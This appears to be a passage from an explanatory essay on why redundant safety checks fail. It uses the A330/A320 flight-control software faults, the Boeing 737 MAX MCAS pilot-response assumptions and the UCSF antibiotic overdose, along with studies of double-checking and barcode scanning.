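In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams studied the failure records of large IBM software products and estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running on one machine. The Qantas flaw was similarly rare, surfacing once in about 3,200 years of flying.

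A year of testing on one machine has about a one in 5,000 chance of revealing any particular fault of this kind. But a product with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years on one machine, so a customer with 1,000 machines would see a failure about every two days. Repairing one fault would hardly change that rate. Adams also noted that repairs can introduce new faults, and he concluded that most customers gained little from installing fixes for rare problems they had not encountered. An airline can't skip the fix for a fault that might bring down an aircraft, but any new software it installs may also introduce new faults.

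### Proof and design evidence

The usual reply to these calculations is that engineers have more evidence about a program than its test results. They can read it, restrict how programmers write it and, in some cases, prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. Such a proof can cover all possible inputs, including those that were never tested.

The computer scientist John Rushby has explained how this could support a claim that testing cannot. If assessors are justifiably 99.9% sure that a program has no fault of a certain kind, the chance that such a fault will ever cause a failure is at most 0.1%, however many hours the fleet flies. Justifying the 99.9% is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that proof and good design can add confidence but doubted that anyone could use them to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour.

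A proof also depends on having the right requirement. Airbus wrote the A330's flight-control requirements in a formal graphical language, which reduced mistakes when programmers turned them into code. On flight 72, the computers did what the requirement specified, but the requirement was wrong. The ATSB reports wide agreement among experts that when software contributes to an accident, the fault is usually in the requirements.

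Airbus might have exposed the flaw by trying to prove a broader requirement, that no data from a single unit, whatever their values or timing, could cause a dive. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would have been a counterexample, and nobody would have had to think of them in advance. The ATSB was less hopeful about the automated safety-analysis tools available in 2011, because they worked from known types of equipment failure and handled only fairly simple ones.

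### Writing the program more than once

Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. As with two human reviewers, the benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass tests on 200 inputs before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and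 as many as eight failed on the same input.

Programs written by programmers who never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails only on a random tenth of those. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

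Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the voting approach, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed a proper development method. They argued that professional teams with a better specification and more thorough testing would have made fewer mistakes in common. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested whether independence could be assumed, and that their results showed it could not.

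Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that, on the experiment's data, three programs voting together would still be far more reliable than a typical single one. But the benefit is much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently, and voting would not have protected flight 72 if every team had received the same faulty rule.

### The A320 recall of 2025

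On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, and the flight diverted to Tampa.

JetBlue traced the problem to an ELAC, one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. Mechanics replaced the computer, tested the system and found no further faults. But if the new computer ran the same version of the software, it would have had any defect in that software too.

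Airbus concluded that the computer was vulnerable to bit flips when it ran a recent software version, L104. A bit flip, or *single event upset*, occurs when a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a bit flip. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. That would be much more serious than what happened on the JetBlue flight or Qantas 72.

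On 28 November, Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told airlines to remove L104 before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were affected. Most could return to the previous version, L103+, fairly quickly, but *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware.

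Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an online discussion among safety engineers, says regulators had long required protection against bit flips. The landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of critical data so that it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. He guesses that L104 added a new function without protecting the data it used. Ordinary testing could easily miss such an omission, because the software would work correctly until a particle hit the right part of the memory at the right moment.

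The particle's source is disputed. Airbus referred to "intense solar radiation", but SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Solar storms are occasional and partly predictable, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so airlines could not have made L104 safe by avoiding storms.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Peter Ladkin (2025) found it odd that the emergency directive referred to replacing or modifying computers if the problem was only in the software. He also thought the evidence about which particles cause bit flips at altitude was weaker than engineers usually assume, though he was relying on his memory of research from decades earlier. A particle may have triggered the data unit's fault on Qantas 72, but the ATSB found too little evidence to decide.

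EASA at first described the computer's malfunction only as "a possible contributing factor", according to AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*. When it replaced the emergency directive the following year, EASA (2026) attributed the vulnerability to a software update. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report in January 2026, but its investigation was still open in May, according to the SCSC Newsletter (2026), from a British association of safety engineers.

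Returning to L103+ was a sensible response to this uncertainty. Airlines did not have to know which particle had struck, or wait for programmers to write and test a repair that might have its own defects. The older version may also have unknown defects, but it had a longer service record. By 1 December, three days after the directive, fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded.

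## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety case that relied on the pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, one faulty sensor led the flight-control software to force the nose down again and again. Boeing had considered unintended activation of this software during development and judged the risk acceptable because it expected pilots to stop the movement within seconds.

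### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing partly countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots also use switches on the control wheel to move the stabilizer and *trim* the aircraft, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They make quick corrections with the elevators, but a stabilizer far enough out of position can overpower them.

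The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both accident investigations. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high, it started again five seconds later. A broken sensor can report a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

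The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contrasts this with an earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column.

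Boeing originally designed the MAX's MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots seldom fly, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall. The low-speed limit was 2.5 degrees. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The Boeing pilot who made the request wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA agreed to the removal. The committee's staff could not establish whether he knew about the redesign.

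### Four seconds

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one class below "hazardous", the class of the Qantas 72 dive, so the design needed less protection against it. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because under the FAA's fail-safe principle no single fault may cause a catastrophe. With the lower rating, Boeing could use one sensor and, in effect, rely on the pilots in place of a second.

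The NTSB lists four assumptions behind the rating: pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, would not need exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing expected a continuous nose-down movement to look like a *runaway stabilizer*, a familiar fault in which the trim motor runs when it should not. Pilots learn to cut power to the motor with two "cutout" switches and then trim with a hand-turned wheel.

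An international panel of regulators examined how quickly Boeing expected this to happen. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so by the time the pilot responded it would have moved

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

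which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* reports that Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions only at a slower 0.20 degrees per second, which gives 0.8 degrees.

The 2016 change made a slow pilot response much more dangerous. At 0.27 degrees per second, the original MCAS would have reached its limit in a little over two seconds, before anyone expected the pilot to act. The revised version could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds at low speed.

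The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second response time. Three of those seconds date back at least to 1968, when crews monitored the autopilot constantly. The experiments on complacency suggest that crews may watch a more reliable machine less closely. The guidance was also written for test pilots, who deliberately wait three seconds before correcting a fault they know is coming. Manufacturers came to use this delay to predict how fast an unsuspecting airline pilot would respond. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

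The rating also implies how reliable the pilots have to be. The usual limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, against one in a billion for the loss of an aircraft. Suppose a failure happens as often as the limit allows, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew doesn't stop it. The share of cases in which the crew may fail is then

(1 / 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 10,000

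To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulator trials with unsuspecting pilots and not one failure.

### What Boeing knew

Boeing's own tests gave it reason to doubt the four-second figure. In November 2012, an engineer described how two Boeing pilots handled a simulated runaway during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used in flight tests. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because it was no longer possible to stop the aircraft from going too fast.

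The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and rate the failure as catastrophic. Boeing settled on "hazardous" for this manoeuvre, citing pilot training, teamwork and a typical response time of four seconds. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he first heard of the result while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff in 2020.

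One of the two company pilots in this test took more than ten seconds to respond, so it is not safe to assume that every airline crew will respond within four. But the test is less closely linked to the crashes than the report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, implies by treating it as a missed warning. Neither accident involved a wind-up turn, and MCAS was still limited to 0.6 degrees in 2012.

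In December 2015, an engineer also asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The following June, after a test pilot complained that MCAS kept undoing his trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, attendees at a meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing's engineers and test pilots considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. That would be true if the pilot completely reversed each movement before the next began.

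The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes how Boeing reassessed the hazard after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the new low-speed case in a simulator and rated it "minor". The high-speed case was more severe, but its limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept the overall rating of "major".

The weakness was in how Boeing simulated the failure. Its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop and felt the column get heavier, but they had no alarms to deal with.

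### Three flights

On a real MAX, a bad angle-of-attack sensor also set off a false stall warning and corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings on one side. The alarms began around take-off, well before MCAS activated, because it stayed off until the crew retracted the flaps. This sequence occurred on three flights, the first two on the same Lion Air aircraft.

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
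|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Alerts | Shaking control column (stall warning); airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a "master caution" |
| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations | Not used | Used after two activations, then apparently reversed |
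| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, killing 189 | Crashed, killing 157 |

The crew of flight 043 had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer before departure, and a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. The captain turned the power off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned the power off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

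On flight 610, the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not, and took about four minutes to find the checklist and start reading. Meanwhile air traffic control, which did not regard the flight as an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain kept trimming the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft kept descending even as the force on the column reached 103 pounds.

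The Ethiopian crew had an advantage because the FAA had issued an emergency directive after the first crash. The directive described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches and used them after the second activation. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and with the motor disconnected they could correct that only with the hand wheel. The first officer said the wheel was not working. Boeing's data later showed that turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force.

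The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the trim power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The crew had identified the right procedure, but using it at that point left them with an aircraft they could barely control.

The NTSB concluded that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely let MCAS activate several times before cutting it off.

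### How much the crews and mechanics contributed

The Lion Air crash had other causes besides Boeing's design. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), which summarises their report, Boeing set events in motion, but the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

One was the sensor itself, which Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had miscalibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA later revoked the company's repair certificate. Mechanics were supposed to check the sensor after fitting it, but the aircraft took off with the sensor off by 21 degrees.

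Maintenance staff had another chance to find the bad sensor after flight 043 landed safely, but the captain's written report left out the stall warning, the nose-down movements and the use of the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position after landing, so their position did not show that the crew had used them. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the airspeed and altitude system, skipped a required leak test and released the aircraft. KNKT criticises this work but finds that the prescribed procedures would not have revealed the bad sensor even if the engineer had completed them.

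A different alert could have led the engineer to the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found out, it decided the defect did not affect safety and left the repair for the next software update. KNKT believes the crew of flight 043 would probably have reported the message, and that the matching maintenance procedure would have revealed the faulty sensor.

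There is evidence against the pilots too. The first officer of flight 610 had a record of trouble handling the aircraft and choosing the right checklist, and the captain's record included a comment that his teamwork needed to improve. Neither declared an emergency, although doing so would have reduced the demands from air traffic control. After Ethiopia published its final report on flight 302 in December 2022, the NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust.

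A better-prepared crew could probably have saved flight 610, since the captain had kept control through most of the activations. But that doesn't justify Boeing's assumptions, one of which was that pilots would not need exceptional skill. Airlines employ some pilots with weak training records, and a safety assessment has to allow for them and for tired or distracted crews.

### The NTSB's recommendations

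The NTSB criticized Boeing for never testing its assumptions against the alarms a real failure would cause. Boeing's safety assessment and simulator tests did not cover how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' choice of procedure. FAA guidance had allowed this omission, so other aircraft could have the same problem.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
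- Manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners should do the same.
- The FAA should encourage foreign regulators to consider the problem in their own certification work.
- The FAA should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond.
- It should then write those methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should set standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts appear.
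- It should then require those systems on airliners.

The fourth recommendation may be the hardest to carry out. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

### The redesign and later rules

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. FAA (2022), a summary of the agency's review, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim as the first three safety issues. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing dealt with each of them:

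- The software compares both sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can no longer move the stabilizer so far that the elevators cannot overcome it.

The sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees on all three flights, so comparing them should have been enough to prevent MCAS from activating. Pilots must also complete a simulator session that covers the changes. They may still face false stall and airspeed warnings, but they no longer have to stop MCAS within seconds. The board also wanted Boeing to rank the alerts so that crews would know which to deal with first, but this was still unresolved when the aircraft returned to service.

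In December 2020, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times. Two years later, Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX from a requirement for a modern alerting system. In return, Boeing must add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must eventually fit both features to MAX aircraft already in service.

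In August 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on system safety, drawing on a working group's 2001 proposals. Manufacturers may still count on pilots to contain a failure, but they must show that crews can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The rule applies mainly to new designs. It does not by itself reopen the assessments of airliners already in service in 2026, although the NTSB had recommended such a review.

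## Hospital medication: an overdose that passed a doctor, a pharmacist, a robot and a nurse

Pilots on the 737 MAX had seconds to respond to a fault. Hospital staff usually have much longer to catch a wrong dose, and more people handle the order. A doctor orders the drug, a pharmacist approves it, a technician or machine packs it, and a nurse gives it to the patient. In 2013, an order for 39 times the right dose of an antibiotic went through all these steps at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a 16-year-old boy swallowed the pills.

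Robert Wachter, who ran the hospital medicine division there, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. He also tells the story in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

### How one pill became 39

The boy had a rare condition that causes repeated infections, and at home he took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. He was in hospital for a colonoscopy. Doctors often set children's doses by weight, so the order screen accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram.

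Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of the book, explains that the doctor first ordered the drug by weight. A pharmacist told her to change the order so that the dose came to 160 mg, which is one pill. She typed 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram. The number of pills implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order became

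160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38½ pills

or one pill for every kilogram he weighed.

Accounts differ on why the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram. Salber writes that it kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, while EyeWorld (2017), an eye surgeons' magazine, reports that this unit was the default for children under 40 kg. Either way, the pharmacist's first check had worked, and the correction introduced the error, much as a correction introduced the A330's flaw.

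An alert appeared when the doctor signed the new order. She had a long list of tasks and took it for another irrelevant warning. According to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". The pharmacist also dismissed an alert, while sharing a cramped room with three other pharmacists and handling warnings about nearly every other drug.

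The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed the pills. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on. Pouring pills was never meant as a check, but it gave someone a chance to notice an error, and the hospital lost that chance when it automated the job.

The nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward and had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a drip before. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the first pill's barcode instead. The scanner showed that the order was for 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he took them all.

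Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

### Following the order and getting the order right

Several of the checks at UCSF could test only whether staff had followed an order, not whether the order was right.

| Step | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The order with a normal dose | She dismissed it |
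| Alert to the pharmacist | The order with a normal dose | The pharmacist dismissed it |
| Packing robot | The pills with the order | It packed all of them |
| Nurse's own judgement | The order with her experience | She had doubts but went ahead |
| Barcode scan | The pill with the order | It matched |

The robot and the scanner both worked correctly. They used the order as their standard, so they could detect only departures from it. Wachter had studied medical errors for 15 years, but he realised only when he analysed this case that the barcode's job at that stage is to "defend the order".

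The nurse took the scan as evidence that the dose was right. Bayes' rule shows why it was no evidence at all:

odds that the order is wrong, after a match = odds before × P(match | order wrong) / P(match | order right)

If the scanner reports a match whenever the pill is the one on the order, a match is equally likely whether the order is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the scan should not have changed how worried the nurse was.

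She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order. But the pharmacist had relied partly on the doctor's good reputation, as Wachter's interviewer recalls from the book. The three confirmations looked separate to the nurse but came mostly from one doctor's typing error, an example of the correlation neglect described earlier.

Even a check that recalculates the dose can fail if it starts from the same wrong information. In AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a clinic's records listed a 17-month-old's weight as 25 kg, which led to a prescription for twice the right dose. The pharmacy would probably have received the same weight, so a pharmacist who recalculated the dose would have got the same answer. The child's mother noticed the mistake and called.

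*Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing* describes a hospital where the doctor's entry on the computer also becomes the label on the medicine. Nobody copies the order by hand, which prevents copying errors. But copying an order also makes somebody read it, so without that step a wrong order can reach the ward after fewer people have looked at it.

Comparing a drug with its order is still worthwhile, because staff carry out many correct orders wrongly. AHRQ PSNet also describes a patient whose doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of an anti-seizure drug. The nurse misread this as 8,000 mg, which would take 32 vials instead of four, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. A scanner that checked the number of vials against the order could have caught the mistake.

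### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

The two alerts at UCSF were the only automatic checks in the table that tested the order itself, and dismissing them was normal. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians override a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

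Clinicians are right to override irrelevant alerts, and most alerts may be irrelevant. The 2025 review describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, but dismissing every alert would still have meant ignoring nearly four significant ones per admission. The centre withdrew the alert system and brought back a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily. The share of justified overrides depends on which alerts a hospital switches on, so one hospital's figure is a poor guide to another's.

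Override rates also combine several kinds of response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses, but the stated reasons don't show whether the doctors followed through. One doctor quoted by EyeWorld always enters "Benefit outweighs risk" when the software requires a reason, just to get past the message.

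Clinicians pay more attention when an alert is narrow. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning about painkillers such as ibuprofen that appears only for patients whose genes make them break the drug down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the study's counts imply a rate of only about 4% for other patients. The difference would not be this large if doctors dismissed alerts purely out of habit. Presumably many doctors who overrode the alert reasoned that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, which may or may not be a good reason to continue.

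Alert systems can help even though people ignore many of the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* reports that decision support has cut medication errors by as much as 81% in some hospitals, though no hospital should expect a reduction that large.

Cutting alerts is also risky, because someone has to decide which warnings to remove. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 survey of Swiss physicians, some complained of too many alerts and others of missing ones. One reported a mix-up between milligrams and millilitres, and another said the software let doctors prescribe dangerously high doses for newborns.

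### Two nurses checking the same dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it, especially for children. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed test of this rule. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's medical record, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

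Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always did one, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Another 92.5% were "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the expected answer. The remaining 6.5% of doses got an incomplete check or none.

Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The data are therefore consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The interval is wide partly because the nurses skipped or cut short only 231 checks, which left few doses for comparison. With only 36 independent checks in the whole group, the study could not show whether independent checking works.

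The results were better where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have asked for help when something looked odd, and a second person asked about a specific doubt is likely to look harder than one who has to sign a form. But the nurses who asked may also have been the more careful ones, in which case the second check explains less of the difference.

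An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, helps explain why independent checks are so rare. The hospital required two signatures, and nurses had come to use primed checks to supply them. One nurse, who had given a patient the same dose for three shifts, asked why she should go through the whole process each time, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The check is hard to sustain because she is usually correct.

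*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found practical obstacles to double-checking, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Across the studies it cites, nurses carried out between about 50% and almost 100% of required double-checks. Those figures often count signatures, so they can be high even when the checks are poor.

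Nurses also miss errors they discuss out loud. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising the error. Emergencies make checking harder, but *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioids, also found poor checking. Participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and fewer than half checked the dose.

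Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, concluded that there was too little evidence to show that two checkers are better than one. They found three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

An older comparison gives some idea of the possible benefit. As *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports, its authors counted 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, and they doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double-check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two gives a rough cost per error prevented:

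107 hours / (2.98 − 2.12) ≈ 124 hours

These numbers come from different hospitals, and checking would take far fewer hours per error where errors are more common. Spending 124 hours on checking is hard to justify for an ordinary tablet, but may be well worth it for a drug that can kill at twice the intended dose.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, takes a similar view in ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It accepts that good studies are scarce but wants hospitals to keep independent double-checks and use them selectively. Zhao and colleagues also recommend concentrating them on higher-risk situations. The evidence seems to best support this selective approach, provided that the second nurse works out the dose from the patient's details before seeing the first nurse's answer. That kind of check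 can catch a wrong order, whereas two nurses who only compared the pills with the screen would have approved all 39.

### What barcodes prevent

Barcode scanning has a stronger record than a check by a second nurse. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) describes a hospital that was introducing barcodes ward by ward in 2005. Nurses scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software compared both with the order. Observers watched 14,041 doses being given.

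| | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with a potentially harmful error other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Orders that staff copied wrongly | 6.1% | 0% |

Non-timing errors fell by 41%, and potentially harmful ones by 51%. Copying errors disappeared because staff no longer copied orders by hand. Doses given at least an hour early or late became 27% less common, though the number of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Poon and colleagues estimated that barcodes could prevent about 95,000 potentially harmful errors a year at that hospital, which gave 5.9 million doses.

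Many errors remained. Wang (2011), in *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors*, points out that nurses did not scan 20% of the doses on the wards with barcodes, which might explain why the fall was not larger. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose those doses kept the old error rate of 11.5%. The rate *x* among scanned doses then satisfies

0.2 × 11.5% + 0.8 × *x* = 6.8%

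which gives *x* ≈ 5.6%. On this assumption, perfect compliance would have lowered the error rate only from 6.8% to 5.6%, so about half of the original errors would have survived even if nurses had scanned every dose.

The study also could not count the kind of error that happened at UCSF. The researchers identified nurses' mistakes by comparing what they gave with what the doctor ordered, so a nurse who gave 39 pills on an order for 39 pills would have been counted as correct. The 41% reduction therefore applies only to departures from orders and does not measure how many orders were wrong.

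Later research broadly supports the result. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcodes reduce errors of dose, drug, patient and route but have little effect on errors of timing. The benefit varies a lot between studies, probably because hospitals differ in how they set up the system and how often nurses work around it.

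Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply drugs in single-dose packs. British wards often use ordinary boxes from a stock cupboard, and patients bring medicines from home that may carry different barcodes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe three British hospital groups where the use of scanning still varies widely between wards years after its introduction.

Partial scanning can even be harmful. *Study shows efficacy of bar code usage* reports on three ways of using barcodes in a hospital pharmacy. When staff had to scan every dose, the dispensing errors that the system was meant to prevent fell by 93% to 96%. Without that requirement, those errors fell by 60% overall, but potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common.

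### Catching a wrong order

Wachter argues in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than they were when staff struggled to read doctors' handwriting. Results from wards that scan barcodes support him. But if machines remove most of the errors made after a drug is ordered, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the order itself, which a barcode scan cannot detect.

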